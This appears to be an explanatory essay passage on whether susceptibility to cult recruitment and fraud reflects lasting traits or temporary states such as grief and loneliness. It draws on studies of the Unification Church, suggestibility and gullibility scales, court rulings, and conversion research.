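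The recruits did not stand out as especially suggestible. Isolated, drifting and unhappy young people, who Barker expected might be the easiest to persuade, tended either not to join or to leave soon after joining. This counts against the idea that the church was recruiting people who were generally easy to persuade. The dip before conversion is a reason not to dismiss temporary states, although converts may remember that time as worse than it was.

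Another of Barker's findings is harder to square with free choice. Among American members, 18% said they hadn't realised they were joining Moon's church until after they had joined. By Barker's own definition, people choose only if they can see their options in advance, and it's difficult to weigh up joining the Unification Church without knowing that it is the Unification Church. Hiding the group's identity from these members was manipulation under the definition used here, and it could have misled people with ordinary judgement. The other 82% did know, so this deception can't explain most American conversions.

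### Galanter's 104 guests

Galanter followed 104 people who attended the church's workshops in the United States at around the same time. After two days 71% had left, and 9% eventually joined. Barker called the results remarkably similar to hers. The agreement gives both findings some support, since a psychiatrist and a sociologist reached them separately in different countries.

The two counts may not apply to the church's most aggressive recruiting. According to Anthony and Robbins, Galanter's workshops were in Los Angeles. Galanter described recruitment in the San Francisco Bay area as generally surreptitious, and the unusually systematic camp at Boonville was in the same part of California. A higher proportion of guests may have joined there.

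In his wider research on converts, Galanter found that 90% had previously been involved in another new religious movement, and that they reported more psychological distress before joining than a matched comparison group. This is compatible with Barker's finding that lasting converts seemed more stable than the workshop guests who left, because Galanter compared his converts with people outside the church. Unhappy people could be more likely to accept an invitation and, once at the workshop, more likely to drop out.

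### What a 10% joining rate can show

In February 1987 the American Psychological Association (1987) and 23 scholars, including Barker, used the joining rates in a brief to the Supreme Court of California. They proposed measuring how coercive a situation is by how much it narrows what most people do. By this measure begging isn't very coercive, because most people walk past a healthy beggar, while most would give money to a mugger holding a knife to their throat. The scholars argued that the church's methods could not be coercive, since nine in ten guests went home from the workshops. The association later withdrew from the brief.

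The argument refutes the view that the techniques are irresistible, but it is much weaker against Singer, who did not claim that they work on everyone. A method can also be manipulative even if it rarely works, just as a statement can be a lie even if it fools only one person in ten.

If the workshops leave most guests unmoved, the scholars wrote, something else must help explain why a few convert. They allowed that the methods might nearly always work on some subgroup, but said that Singer had not identified one. Even if someone did, they argued, its members might simply be searching for meaning or want a community, and that would not justify a court in protecting them from a church that offers what they are looking for.

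A joining rate can't show whether such a subgroup exists, because the same rate can occur with or without one. Suppose 1,000 people attend a workshop and 100 of them join. Those 100 may have been susceptible and the other 900 immune. Or all 1,000 may have had the same 10% chance of joining, and which of them joined depended on chance events, such as who sat next to whom at dinner.

Inviting the 900 refusers to a second, identical workshop would separate the two. If they are immune, none of them will join and the total will stay at 10%. If each has a 10% chance, another 90 will join, and the total will reach 19%:

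1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19

Real people probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If 200 of the original guests had an even chance of joining and the rest had none, the first workshop would still recruit 100. The second would recruit 50 more, for a total of 15%.

The timing of the second workshop would matter too. Suppose only people going through a difficult period ever join, and one person in ten is in such a period at any time. A workshop held a week later would recruit almost none of the refusers, because nearly all of them would still be feeling fine. A workshop held two years later might recruit close to a tenth of them, because different people would be having difficulties by then. So a researcher who repeated the workshop only once, and soon, could easily mistake a passing state for a lasting trait.

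Nobody appears to have run this experiment on recruitment to a religious movement. The closest substitute that Anthony and Robbins describe is a 1980 survey of 1,000 high-school students around San Francisco by the psychologists Philip Zimbardo and Cynthia Hartley. Among students whom a cult recruiter had already approached, 45% were open to an invitation to an event, compared with 60% of the others. Anthony and Robbins take this as a sign that contact puts many people off. But the survey compared different students, not the same students before and after contact, and going to an event is a much smaller commitment than joining. The two groups probably differed before recruiters approached one of them, since the students who had been approached also had worse grades and engaged in more spiritual practices.

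There is better evidence that some people are more likely than others to join such groups. Barker's joiners differed from her other guests in their upbringing and ideals. And 90% of Galanter's converts had already been in another movement, which would be very surprising if joining were pure luck. This evidence doesn't show how much more likely these people are to join, or whether they are easier to manipulate in other ways.

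Defenders of the brainwashing theory also think that the critics are wrong to call the Unification Church's recruitment rate low. They point out that only about 1% of the audience at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies answered the call to come forward, and those people then went home to their jobs and families. The Unification Church turned 4% of its guests into full-time members who were still there two years later. The defenders add that brainwashing could still have taken place even though some people got away.

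The comparison is a useful reminder that 90% refusal is normal for any attempt to change someone's religion. But it exaggerates the power of a single weekend, because the people who joined had usually gone on to the seven-day and 21-day workshops. Also, many people at a Christian rally are already Christians, while the church's guests were the one in 100 people approached in the street who had said yes. As a share of everyone approached, the 4% becomes about one in 2,500. A fair test would offer the same sort of people a month with the Moonies or a month with an ordinary evangelical church, and nobody has done that either.

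### Why some people say yes

The critics still have to explain why some people join. In *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions*, Richardson (1993) thinks that the brainwashing theorists treat converts as too passive. Many converts go looking for groups and try out different ways of living, and he argues that the theorists relabel this interest as vulnerability. He also notes that the Unification Church probably never had more than 10,000 American members, which would be strange if it had a powerful technique for converting people. But a movement's size is weak evidence by itself, because it also depends on how many people the members approach and how many leave.

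Barker once said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies. Indignant listeners called in, including the chair of an anti-cult organisation who knew of hundreds of people who had joined. Barker and the chair could both have been right, because so many of the people who joined later left.

A survey of the San Francisco Bay Area in the early 1970s gives some support to the idea of the active seeker. As Anthony and Robbins report, the sociologist Robert Wuthnow measured how much people knew about new religions, how liberal their attitudes were, and whether they were free to experiment, for instance because they were single and had no settled career. Of those who scored high on all three, seven in eight found Eastern religious groups attractive and half had taken part in one. As few as 5% of people with very low scores were attracted. Personal troubles made little difference unless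 these other conditions were already present. But many of the groups Wuthnow studied, such as those teaching yoga, asked far less of people than the Unification Church did.

The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge put more weight on friendship. In their view, people usually join a religious group because they have friends or relatives in it, and they come to share its beliefs because they care what those people think. This explains why people approached in the street almost always walk on. It also fits Geri-Ann Galanti's weekend at Camp K, where she became fond of two members but found the lectures dull.

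Friendship is a less mysterious explanation than brainwashing, but both explain belief by the company a person keeps. Barker's (1986) survey of the research, *Religious Movements*, cites Theodore Long and Jeffrey Hadden, who asked whether accounts in which people drift into a group through social ties differ much from the brainwashing model. The remaining difference is partly a matter of honesty. If a newcomer's friends in the group like her and would still like her if she turned the group down, they have influenced her as friends normally do. If they were friendly on instructions and would drop her as soon as she refused, they deceived her.

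Anthony and Robbins offer a third explanation, in which personality again plays a part. They think demanding movements attract people who already want absolute answers, and that membership then strengthens that desire. They take the idea from Lifton. The most complete convert Lifton described, Father Simon, had earlier embraced Catholicism, American know-how and Chinese life with equal conviction.

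That is a claim about a trait, though it comes from critics who reject the picture of the weak-willed recruit. But the trait would make people susceptible to some influences and not others. Someone who longs for certainty might be easy for a strict sect to recruit and very hard for an easy-going one. A person can therefore be a likely convert without being generally gullible, and nobody could say who was at risk without knowing what the recruiter was offering. The account is difficult to test with Lifton's cases, because Lifton already knew that Father Simon had converted when he looked for the roots of the conversion in Simon's past.

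### Joining by choice and staying under control

Even when someone joins a group freely, we can infer little from that about what happens afterwards. Barker's *In God's Name* describes a woman she calls Amy, whom she had known for about ten years. Amy came from a privileged home with an overbearing father. In her early twenties she answered an advertisement for yoga classes, liked the teachers' combination of meditation and work for the poor, and eventually moved in with them. She told Barker that the ideology "fitted my way of thinking before joining".

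Once Amy had moved in, the group detached her from her family and former friends. When members became too close to each other, it sent them to different parts of the world. When she expressed doubts, her superiors told her not to intellectualise. She fasted regularly and slept little. At a remote training centre in South America, a trainer humiliated and sexually abused her on the pretext of teaching her detachment. Amy later went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking that could have killed her and many other people.

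Barker rejects the description of Amy as a brainwashed zombie. She thinks no one could have pressed a button and turned an idealistic young woman into a terrorist. She explains the change by a gradual build-up of pressures, many of which are also on Lifton's and Singer's lists. The disagreement here is smaller than the arguments over the word "brainwashing" suggest. Barker's workshop figures are evidence against the claim that a managed weekend can convert almost anybody. They have little bearing on Benjamin Zablocki's narrower claim that a group can trap some of its members after they have joined. The number of members who leave is more relevant to his claim. It shows that most Moonies could get out, but Amy belonged to a different and much harsher group.

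### What former members say

The critics also distrust the brainwashing theorists' sources. In her 1986 survey, Barker writes that supporters of the theory had rarely studied current members and relied mainly on people who had left, especially after deprogramming. Researchers repeatedly found that deprogrammed members condemned their old groups more strongly than those who had left on their own initiative.

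Richardson points out that deprogrammers often held people by force and justified this by telling them that the group had brainwashed them. A deprogramming succeeded when the person came to agree. So when a deprogrammed Moonie told a psychologist that the church had controlled her mind, she might have been repeating what the deprogrammer had told her.

This is a serious objection to studies in which most participants had been through deprogramming, such as Flo Conway's. It has less force against Langone's later survey, where few had. The difference could also have arisen because parents were readiest to hire a deprogrammer when a son or daughter seemed most changed. Deprogrammers would then have been removing people whose experiences had already been worse.

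Contented members' accounts can also be biased. They told Barker that they had joined entirely of their own free will, but she didn't take this at face value, nor did she accept talk of mind control. She notes that most people's accounts of converting and of leaving become more selective over time. Counts of who attended, joined and left are therefore more dependable than either side's stories, though they can't measure what those people experienced.

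### Two court rulings

The brief with the beggar and the mugger concerned David Molko and Tracy Leal, two former Moonies who were suing the church. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*, they said that recruiters had denied belonging to the church and then used subtle mind-control techniques to convert them. The brief pointed out that Molko and Leal did not claim they were unaware of the church's identity when they joined. Their case therefore depended on whether the lie had drawn them into a setting that left them unable to decide for themselves by the time they learned the truth.

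In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), the Supreme Court of California ruled six to one that a jury could hear fraud claims against the Unification Church. The court held that the constitution fully protects religious belief, but that the state may restrict conduct, including deceptive recruiting. It dismissed a false imprisonment claim. Carl Anderson, dissenting in part, argued that persuading someone without force is not unlawful and that courts should not review a religious conversion.

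Two years later Steven Fishman, charged with mail fraud in a federal court in California, argued in his defence that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. The judge refused to let Singer and Ofshe testify about thought reform, because scientists did not generally accept their theory as applied to groups that use no physical force. Anthony and Robbins note that the California state court had earlier read Lifton and Schein as saying that brainwashing is remarkably effective, while the federal court found their work more ambiguous.

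The rulings are compatible because the courts were answering different questions. In Molko's case, the California judges decided that former members could take a church to trial for lying to them, without deciding that the church had brainwashed anyone. In Fishman's case, the judge decided what an expert could tell a jury, and left open whether anybody had deceived Fishman. In a separate case, a California appeal court rejected the claim that the Hare Krishna movement had used brainwashing to keep a girl called Robin George in its temples against her will. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*, the court relied on the 1988 ruling, which required her to show that the Krishnas had physically stopped her from leaving.

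## The case that some people are more easily led than others

Singer's task force and Barker disagreed about what a weekend with the Moonies does to people, but neither thought the recruits were mostly weak-willed. People who hold the trait view disagree with both. Psychologists have spent decades developing tests to measure lasting differences in how easily people give in. If Beth has always been easily led, she should have scored high on at least one of these tests before she met the recruiter.

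### The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale

Gisli Gudjonsson, a forensic psychologist at King's College London, developed his suggestibility scale in the 1980s to assess how far witnesses and suspects give in to leading questions and pressure. The examiner reads out a short story and asks the person to repeat as much of it as possible. In the version used in *Reducing interrogative suggestibility*, a couple save a boy from an accident. About fifty minutes later the examiner asks twenty questions, fifteen of them misleading. According to *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*, five of the fifteen offer a choice between two wrong answers, and five suggest plausible details that the story never mentioned. In a made-up example of the first kind, the examiner might ask whether the boy's bicycle was red or green when the story said it was blue.

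The Yield score is how many of the 15 misleading questions the person goes along with. The examiner then tells the person that they have made mistakes, whatever their answers were, and asks all 20 questions again. The Shift score is how many answers the person changes.

total suggestibility = Yield + Shift

People can score high on accepting false details and low on changing their answers under criticism, or the reverse. Somebody with a poor memory may accept a false detail and then stick to it when criticised, while an anxious person may answer everything correctly at first and then abandon those answers when the examiner objects. Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, gave the test to 560 students and found that their answers separated into these two factors.

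People who give way during the test don't necessarily believe the suggestion. Gudjonsson, Giostra and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility*, tested 454 Italian schoolchildren aged 10 to 15. The children went along with an average of 7.5 of the 15 misleading questions, but when they retold the story a week later, they included an average of only 0.7 false details from those questions. The correlation between Yield and these later errors was just .22. Yield and Shift are relevant when a fraudster needs agreement only for an afternoon, but they are less informative about whether someone will adopt a religion.

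The scale became important in English law through the case of Engin Raghip, one of three men convicted of murdering a policeman during a riot in Tottenham, London, in 1985. As Gudjonsson (2021) recounts in *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions*, an expert tested Raghip before the trial and found his suggestibility average. Gudjonsson tested him twice in 1988 and found him abnormally suggestible both times, mainly because he couldn't cope with pressure. The Court of Appeal turned Raghip down because the experts' results conflicted. Gudjonsson then discovered that Raghip had been suspicious of the first expert and annoyed with him, which the expert confirmed. Gudjonsson's research on how suspicion and anger affect the scores helped get the case back to court, and Raghip went free in 1991.

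Raghip's case was a success for the scale, as is often said, but it is awkward for a pure trait view, since bad temper was apparently enough to make an abnormally suggestible man look average. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to immediate and delayed suggestibility* sets out the theory behind the test, which would predict something like this. It holds that people are most suggestible when they are unsure of their memory, expect to be able to answer, and trust the person asking. Trust varies from person to person, but most people also trust some questioners more than others.

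### Hypnosis, gullibility and persuasion

Hypnotic suggestibility is the capacity to respond to direct suggestions in a way that feels involuntary. On the Harvard scale, the most widely used group test, participants listen to a relaxation exercise and then to twelve suggestions, such as that they can't move an arm or that they can hear a sound that isn't there. Afterwards they report which ones worked.

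The scores change little over time. Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo (1989), in *On the degree of stability of measured hypnotizability over a 25-year period*, retested 50 people who had first taken a similar twelve-item test as students. The correlation between the first and last scores was .71, and the typical person's score had changed by one point. According to Hypnosis and Suggestion's *How is hypnosis measured?*, some researchers still refuse to call hypnotizability a trait. They argue that training can raise the scores, which are stable only as long as nobody tries to change them.

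Two newer questionnaires are more closely related to fraud. Teunisse, Case and colleagues (2020) devised a twelve-item Gullibility Scale in *I should have known better*. People rate how easily others persuade them and how bad they are at noticing signs that someone is untrustworthy. Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) combined existing questionnaires into a longer test of susceptibility to persuasion in *We will make you like our research*. Its ten parts include self-control, thrill-seeking, social influence, attitudes to advertising and the wish to own things that other people don't.

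The table gives each test's internal consistency, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a person's answers to the test's items agree. Researchers usually want about .70 or more. The figure for the Gullibility Scale comes from a sample of Chinese university students in *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*.

| Test | What the person does | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale | Answers misleading questions, then answers them again after criticism | .82 for Yield, .70 for Shift |
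| Gudjonsson Compliance Scale | Marks 20 statements about pleasing people and avoiding conflict as true or false | .73 |
| Harvard hypnosis scale | Reports which of 12 suggestions worked | .68 |
| Gullibility Scale | Rates 12 statements about being easily fooled | .74 |
| Susceptibility to persuasion | Rates 54 statements on ten subjects | .81 |

These are respectable figures. They show that each test measures something fairly consistently, though not necessarily what its name suggests.

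### Do the scores predict what happens to people?

*The Gullible Person* (Teunisse, 2022) reports that people who had fallen for scams scored higher on the Gullibility Scale than students, members of the public or members of a sceptics' society. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who has just lost her savings to a fraudster has good reason to tick "I am easily fooled", even if she would have denied it a year earlier.

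George, Teunisse and Case (2020), in *Gotcha! Behavioural validation of the Gullibility Scale*, avoided the problem by giving 219 psychology students the questionnaire first and sending them fake phishing emails six weeks later. Those who clicked on a link had scored significantly higher than those who didn't. All the students were sent the emails, so a difference in exposure can't easily explain the result. Clicking a link is very different from handing over money, but the trait view needs more studies of this kind.

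Modic and colleagues surveyed 6,609 volunteers about actual losses to scams. The volunteers had seen the survey advertised on a BBC website, and most had degrees. Of all the participants, 42% had replied to at least one of ten kinds of scam in the past three years, and 22% had lost something. Their overall scores on the susceptibility test had a correlation of .25 with how plausible they had found the scams, so the test accounted for about 6% of the differences in plausibility.

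Personality also seemed to matter less at each later stage. Eight of the test's ten parts helped predict who would find a scam plausible, and five helped predict who would reply. Only one, the desire for uniqueness, clearly predicted who would lose something. Each extra point on it raised the odds of loss by 7%, while having replied to a scam multiplied them almost twelvefold.

That comparison is a little unfair to the trait view, because the last calculation holds constant whether people had believed and replied to a scam. Suppose a man who badly wants unusual things replies to an offer of a rare watch and loses £500. His personality contributed to the loss by making him reply, even though it adds little to the prediction once the researcher knows that he replied. But the volunteers answered the personality questions after the scams, so the survey can't show whether the traits or the scams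 came first.

Williams, Beardmore and Joinson (2017), in *Individual differences in susceptibility to online influence*, cite research suggesting that a small number of people are at risk of falling victim repeatedly. A lasting weakness would produce that pattern, but so would fraudsters who return to anyone who has paid them before. Both explanations could be true of the same person.

False confessions are too common to be explained by a tiny group of suggestible people. Gudjonsson's review reports surveys in which about 20% of Icelandic prisoners and suspects, and 33% of Scottish prisoners, said they had at some point confessed to something they hadn't done. Among 2,726 pupils whom the police had questioned in seven European countries, 14% said the same. Nobody could check most of these claims, and prisoners have probably faced far more questioning than other people. Experts on confessions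 agree that suggestible and compliant people are more likely to confess falsely.

The length of questioning seems to matter as well. Interrogations that led to proven false confessions in the United States lasted an average of 16.3 hours, while American police officers estimated that theirs usually took between 1.6 and 4.2 hours. Long questioning may wear innocent people down, but innocent people may also hold out longer, which would partly explain the long interrogations.

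### Ageing and cognitive decline

Old age is the most familiar example of lasting susceptibility. *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults* describes a five-item questionnaire on which older people tend to score worse the older they are and the lower their cognitive function, literacy and psychological well-being. But some of its items measure exposure as much as susceptibility. *Practical judgment in aging* gives the examples of answering calls from unknown numbers and staying on the phone with a telemarketer.

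Japanese research is less clear about the role of cognitive decline. *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* introduced a nine-item scale based partly on interviews with fraud victims, but one of its main comparisons does not support its title. According to *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults*, total scores did not differ significantly between people with and without cognitive decline. The scale also had low internal consistency, which would make a real difference harder to detect.

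Even where decline does raise susceptibility, it fits neither side of the argument neatly. A woman might handle money shrewdly until she is 75 and then begin to lose her memory. She had no unusual weakness earlier in life, but her condition won't pass as grief might. From 76 onwards she may be consistently easier to deceive than her neighbours, which is enough to count as a trait. But many people who live long enough could end up in the same position.

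### Is there a separate group?

The evidence so far supports the claim that some people are more susceptible to manipulation than others. That doesn't mean they form a separate group, just as being tall doesn't make someone a separate kind of person.

Psychologists can test for this with a method called taxometric analysis. They simulate two sets of data, one in which everyone lies on a continuum and one in which a separate group exists, and then check which set the real scores resemble more. The result is an index:

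index = error of the continuum model ÷ (error of the continuum model + error of the separate-group model)

A figure below .45 favours a continuum, and one above .55 favours a separate group. Reshetnikov and Terhune (2022), in *Taxometric evidence for a dimensional latent structure of hypnotic suggestibility*, applied the method to 584 people who had taken the Harvard test. Their average results were between .39 and .41, which favours a continuum. Researchers often describe 10–15% of the population as highly hypnotisable, but this evidence suggests that the cutoff is a convenient division of a gradual range.

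The matter isn't quite settled. An earlier taxometric study (1996) found a separate group, though its methods are biased towards finding one. *HGSHS-5:G* reports that early scores on the Stanford hypnosis scale had two peaks. Reshetnikov and Terhune concede that only a quarter of the Harvard suggestions involve perception or memory. Those suggestions best identify the most responsive people, so the test may have missed a small group at the top.

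Psychological differences don't usually divide people into separate groups. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 317 taxometric findings on personality and mental disorder, and those favouring a continuum outnumbered those favouring a separate group by five to one. This suggests, but doesn't show, that gullibility and suggestibility under questioning also lie on a continuum.

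### Do the tests agree with one another?

If being easily led were a single trait, people who scored high on one test would tend to score high on the others, and sometimes they do. Compliance, in Gudjonsson's sense, means going along with a request to please someone or avoid a quarrel, without necessarily believing what the person says. In his original study of 119 adults, compliance correlated .40 with Yield and .53 with Shift. Among the Italian children, the correlations were .50 and .17. So compliant people are somewhat more suggestible, but the two traits aren't the same, and the relation between them varies between groups.

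Other connections that one might expect are weak or absent. Patricia Register and John Kihlstrom, in *Hypnosis and Interrogative Suggestibility* (1988), found little relation between hypnotic suggestibility and giving way to leading questions, so a person who is hard to hypnotize could still agree with what a detective implied. Teunisse found that gullibility was unrelated to how trusting people were or how well they did on reasoning tests. It was associated with lower social intelligence, which might help explain why a clever person can miss signs that others notice at once.

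These results weaken the case for general gullibility more than the case for traits that make someone susceptible to a particular kind of influence. Beth might have a lasting difficulty with criticism, which would put her at risk in an interrogation but have little effect on how she responds to a free dinner. Anthony and Robbins suggest that strict movements attract people who long for certainty, which is also a claim about one kind of influence.

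### Clinicians on cult members

Clinicians who examined cult members disagreed widely about how many had been unwell before joining. The psychiatrist John Clark, a strong critic of cults, studied more than 60 people at various stages of involvement. He judged that about 60% had been seriously disturbed and unhappy for years, and that many of these had sought conversion more than once. He considered the other 40% essentially normal. Singer put the normal share at about 75%.

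Clark and Singer were judging people they had met through clinical work or interviews, and may have defined "normal" differently. Clark did not think his own figures supported a search for the typical convert's personality. He warned that such searches had obscured the "nearly universal susceptibility to sudden change in the general population".

Galanter, Rabkin and colleagues (1979) used a more representative sample of 237 Unification Church members in *The "Moonies"*. Before joining, 30% had sought professional help for emotional problems, and 6% had been in hospital for them. As members, they still had lower well-being than people of the same age and sex outside the church, although they said they felt better than before their conversion. Converts have a reason to remember their old lives as miserable, but their reports of hospital stays are less likely to be false.

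The 30% means little without knowing how many comparable people had sought help. Across seven studies, the share of members who had received counselling before they joined ranged from 7% among Barker's British Moonies to 62% in a study by Mark Sirkin and Bruce Grellong. In Sirkin and Grellong's comparison group of young Jewish people, 33% had had counselling, so the cult members in their study were nearly twice as likely to have had it. Some critics of cults instead compared that 33% with the average for members across all seven studies, about a third, and concluded that joiners were much like everyone else. Counselling may be a sign of unhappiness or of willingness to ask for help, and either could make someone more likely to accept an invitation.

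Barker's survey of the research found that studies using standard psychological tests to compare cult members with the normal population had mostly turned up little evidence that converts were abnormally weak. Clinicians such as Stephen Ash disputed this. But Ash believed that cults cause a recognisable illness, and if he was right, members' problems after joining would be a poor guide to what they were like before.

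Both kinds of study can miss people. Langone, in *Research on Destructive Cults*, points out that only 66% of the married Moonies in one of Galanter's later studies returned their questionnaires, and suggests that unhappy members may have been the ones who didn't. *A clinical study of four Unification church members* found that four women shared idealism, a mystical outlook and a habit of wishing away threatening perceptions. That habit sounds like a weakness against manipulation, but many people who never join anything may have it too.

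More importantly, these clinicians were mostly measuring distress, which isn't the same as suggestibility. A cheerful person may be easily led, and the unhappiest guests at Barker's workshops tended not to join.

### Persons and situations

Susceptibility tests correlate only weakly with falling for fraud, and weak correlations like these led Walter Mischel to doubt that people have stable traits. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), he wrote that correlations between trait measures and behaviour usually don't exceed about .30. A correlation of that size explains 9% of the variation in behaviour, and many readers assumed that the situation explained most of the other 91%.

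David Funder and Daniel Ozer checked that assumption in *Behavior as a Function of the Situation* (1983). They converted the results of some of the most famous experiments on the power of situations into correlations. The effect of being in a hurry on whether people stopped to help a stranger was .39, and the effect of the number of bystanders was .38. All the correlations were between about .36 and .42, only a little larger than the ones for traits that Mischel had criticised as small.

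A correlation of this size is more useful than 9% sounds. Suppose half of a group would fall for a fraud, and a test that correlates .30 with falling for it splits the group into a more susceptible half and a less susceptible half. About 65% of the more susceptible half would fall for it, compared with 35% of the less susceptible half. A bank would find such a test useful, even though it would be wrong about roughly one customer in three.

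Two of the situational effects that Funder and Ozer converted came from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers they were helping with research on learning, and instructed them to give another man a stronger electric shock each time he answered wrongly. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. Milgram changed the arrangements from one group to the next and counted how many volunteers in each continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

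| Arrangement | Volunteers who continued to the end |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch while the volunteer does another task | 93% |
| The volunteer presses the switch and hears the victim from the next room | about 65% |
| The victim is in the same room | 40% |
| The experimenter gives his orders by telephone | about 20% |
| Two other apparent volunteers refuse to go on | 10% |

Personality differences between the groups could not plausibly explain why obedience ranged from 10% to 93%. But people in the same setup also behaved differently, and Alan Elms and Milgram later found that obedient volunteers had more authoritarian attitudes than defiant ones.

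The table also bears on whether susceptible people are a small group. If everyone had a fixed breaking point, about 10% would obey even after seeing others refuse, and about 7% would refuse even when someone else pressed the switch. The remaining 83% would obey or refuse depending on the arrangement. This is only a rough illustration, since different people took part each time, the tasks were not identical, and some volunteers suspected that the shocks weren't real. But it shows how people could have lasting differences while the setting still determined what most of them did.

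Hypnosis gives a cleaner example. Cosmic Pancakes' *John F Kihlstrom Interview (Part 2)* describes a 1961 experiment by André Weitzenhoffer and Bernard Sjoberg, who gave people 17 suggestions with and without hypnosis. The two sets of scores correlated at .79, so the people who responded most without hypnosis were largely those who responded most with it. Hypnosis also raised the average score by 0.8 of a standard deviation, enough to put an average hypnotised person above nearly four-fifths of the unhypnotised group.

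In 2001 William Fleeson offered evidence for treating a trait as a distribution of a person's states. He asked people to report how they were behaving several times a day for two or three weeks. The typical person was at different times very outgoing, very withdrawn and nearly everything in between. But each person's average hardly changed from one part of the study to another.

Applied to manipulation, this would mean that Anna and Beth both have good days and bad days. Suppose Anna gives way to 5% of the attempts that she meets and Beth to 15%. If each meets twenty independent attempts, the chance of giving way at least once is:

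Anna: 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Beth: 1 − 0.85²⁰ = 96%

Beth is three times as susceptible, and a good test might detect the difference. Anna will still probably be caught sooner or later.

### Do persuasive messages move some groups more than others?

Experiments on political persuasion suggest that groups can differ very little in how easily they are persuaded. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 participants. On average, an advertisement changed people's opinion of a candidate by about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in contested and safe states.

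In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock argues that when people on opposite sides of an issue receive the same information, both usually move a little in the direction it supports, and by similar amounts. They still disagree afterwards because they started with different views. If Republicans and Democrats respond so similarly to a message that one side dislikes, it's less plausible that a large part of the public is far easier to persuade than the rest.

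These experiments compare the averages of groups that researchers chose in advance, mostly by party or background, and not by suggestibility. Two groups can have the same average even if each contains a few people who change their minds completely and many who don't change at all. Coppock's participants also received a message from a stranger, which they could weigh or ignore. Manipulation often depends on someone pretending to be a friend or telling a false story, and a person may be easier to deceive than her neighbours even if she is no easier to persuade with an argument.

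## The case that grief, loneliness and upheaval open people to influence

Beth's father died a few months before she met the recruiter outside the library. Many people who work with former cult members think this timing explains most of what happened, though it would hardly matter if she had always been easily led. In the Los Angeles Times' *When Worlds Collide* (1993), Rachel Andres, an expert on cults, describes break-ups, deaths and other major changes as "transition times in life" that leave some people open to a group's appeal. Moving to a new city or losing a job might do the same. At such times, the person's old ties have gone or weakened and nothing has replaced them yet.

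Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, describe a theory that would explain this. According to the theory, it usually takes a crisis to make someone consider a new outlook, because most people find their lives meaningful enough to carry on as they are and changing one's whole outlook is uncomfortable.

However, loss can't be enough by itself to draw people into cults. Another expert in the same newspaper article says that few elderly people are in cults. Old people lose spouses and friends far more often than students do, so if bereavement alone led people to join, cults would have many elderly members. Perhaps recruiters ignore older people, or older people are less willing to give up their homes and habits.

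### How upheaval might lower resistance

The simplest explanation is that lonely people want company and will accept it on worse terms. That company might come from a group, a chatbot or a swindler posing as a suitor. Ullman (1989), in *The Transformed Self*, concluded from her interviews with religious converts that most had been drawn more to a person or a group of friends than to a doctrine. One convert to Judaism told her, "I fell in love with the rabbi." The psychiatrist Marc Galanter also found that guests who joined the Unification Church after its American workshops had a stronger need for company than those who went home. Both groups had met the recruiters, so meeting them can't alone explain the difference. But a strong need for company could be a lasting trait or the result of recent loneliness.

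A second possibility is that isolated people have nobody to check a claim with. Beth might once have rung her father to ask what he thought of the free dinner. Galanter's joiners had fewer ties outside the church than the guests who left, and in the 2019 survey of people targeted by scams, those with nobody to discuss the offer with were more likely to lose money. Happy people could be isolated in this way too, such as someone who has just moved across the country for a wonderful job.

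Upheaval also takes up attention. A newly bereaved person may be arranging a funeral, closing bank accounts and answering letters while thinking mostly about the death. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (1990), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues told people whether statements were true or false, and sometimes interrupted them with another task. The interruptions made people more likely to remember false statements as true, but no more likely to remember true statements as false. If grief interrupts people in a similar way, they may accept a claim because they never get round to rejecting it. But the experiment didn't study grieving people, and its interruptions were brief.

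The remaining explanation is that joining a group makes a distressed person feel better. Galanter called this the relief effect. He observed that members of the groups he studied felt less distress the closer they felt to one another, and more when they drew away. A member who begins to doubt and keeps to herself will therefore feel worse, and better again when she returns to the others. This rewards her for staying even if nobody threatens her, and the reward is larger if she was more distressed to begin with. In *The "Moonies"*, Galanter and his colleagues also drew on attribution theory, which concerns how people explain their own feelings and behaviour. Someone who feels better after three weeks of good company may attribute the improvement to the group's teaching rather than to the company.

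The relief effect better explains why people stay than why they first accept an invitation, since they have to spend time with a group before they can feel any relief. Offering relief isn't necessarily manipulation, because a choir or a bereavement group can do it honestly. It becomes manipulation when a group causes the distress to relieve it, or uses a member's fear of losing the relief to stop her from thinking about whether the teaching is true.

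These explanations lead to different predictions. If Beth's problem is loneliness, she should be at risk from romance fraud but no more likely than Anna to pay a fake parcel charge. If it is lack of attention, she may well pay the parcel charge, and a quiet afternoon to think might protect her from both frauds. Studies that only record whether converts were "under stress" can't show which explanation is right.

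### What converts remember

Much of the research on conversion began with the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark, who reconstructed the life histories of early Unification Church members on the American West Coast. In 1965 they proposed that a person converts after passing through seven conditions:

1. They feel strong tension over a long period.
2. They tend to see problems in religious terms.
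3. They come to regard themselves as a religious seeker.
4. They meet the group at a turning point in their life.
5. They form a bond with a member, or already have one.
6. They have no close ties outside the group, or those ties lose their influence.
7. They spend a great deal of time with members, if they are to become fully active.

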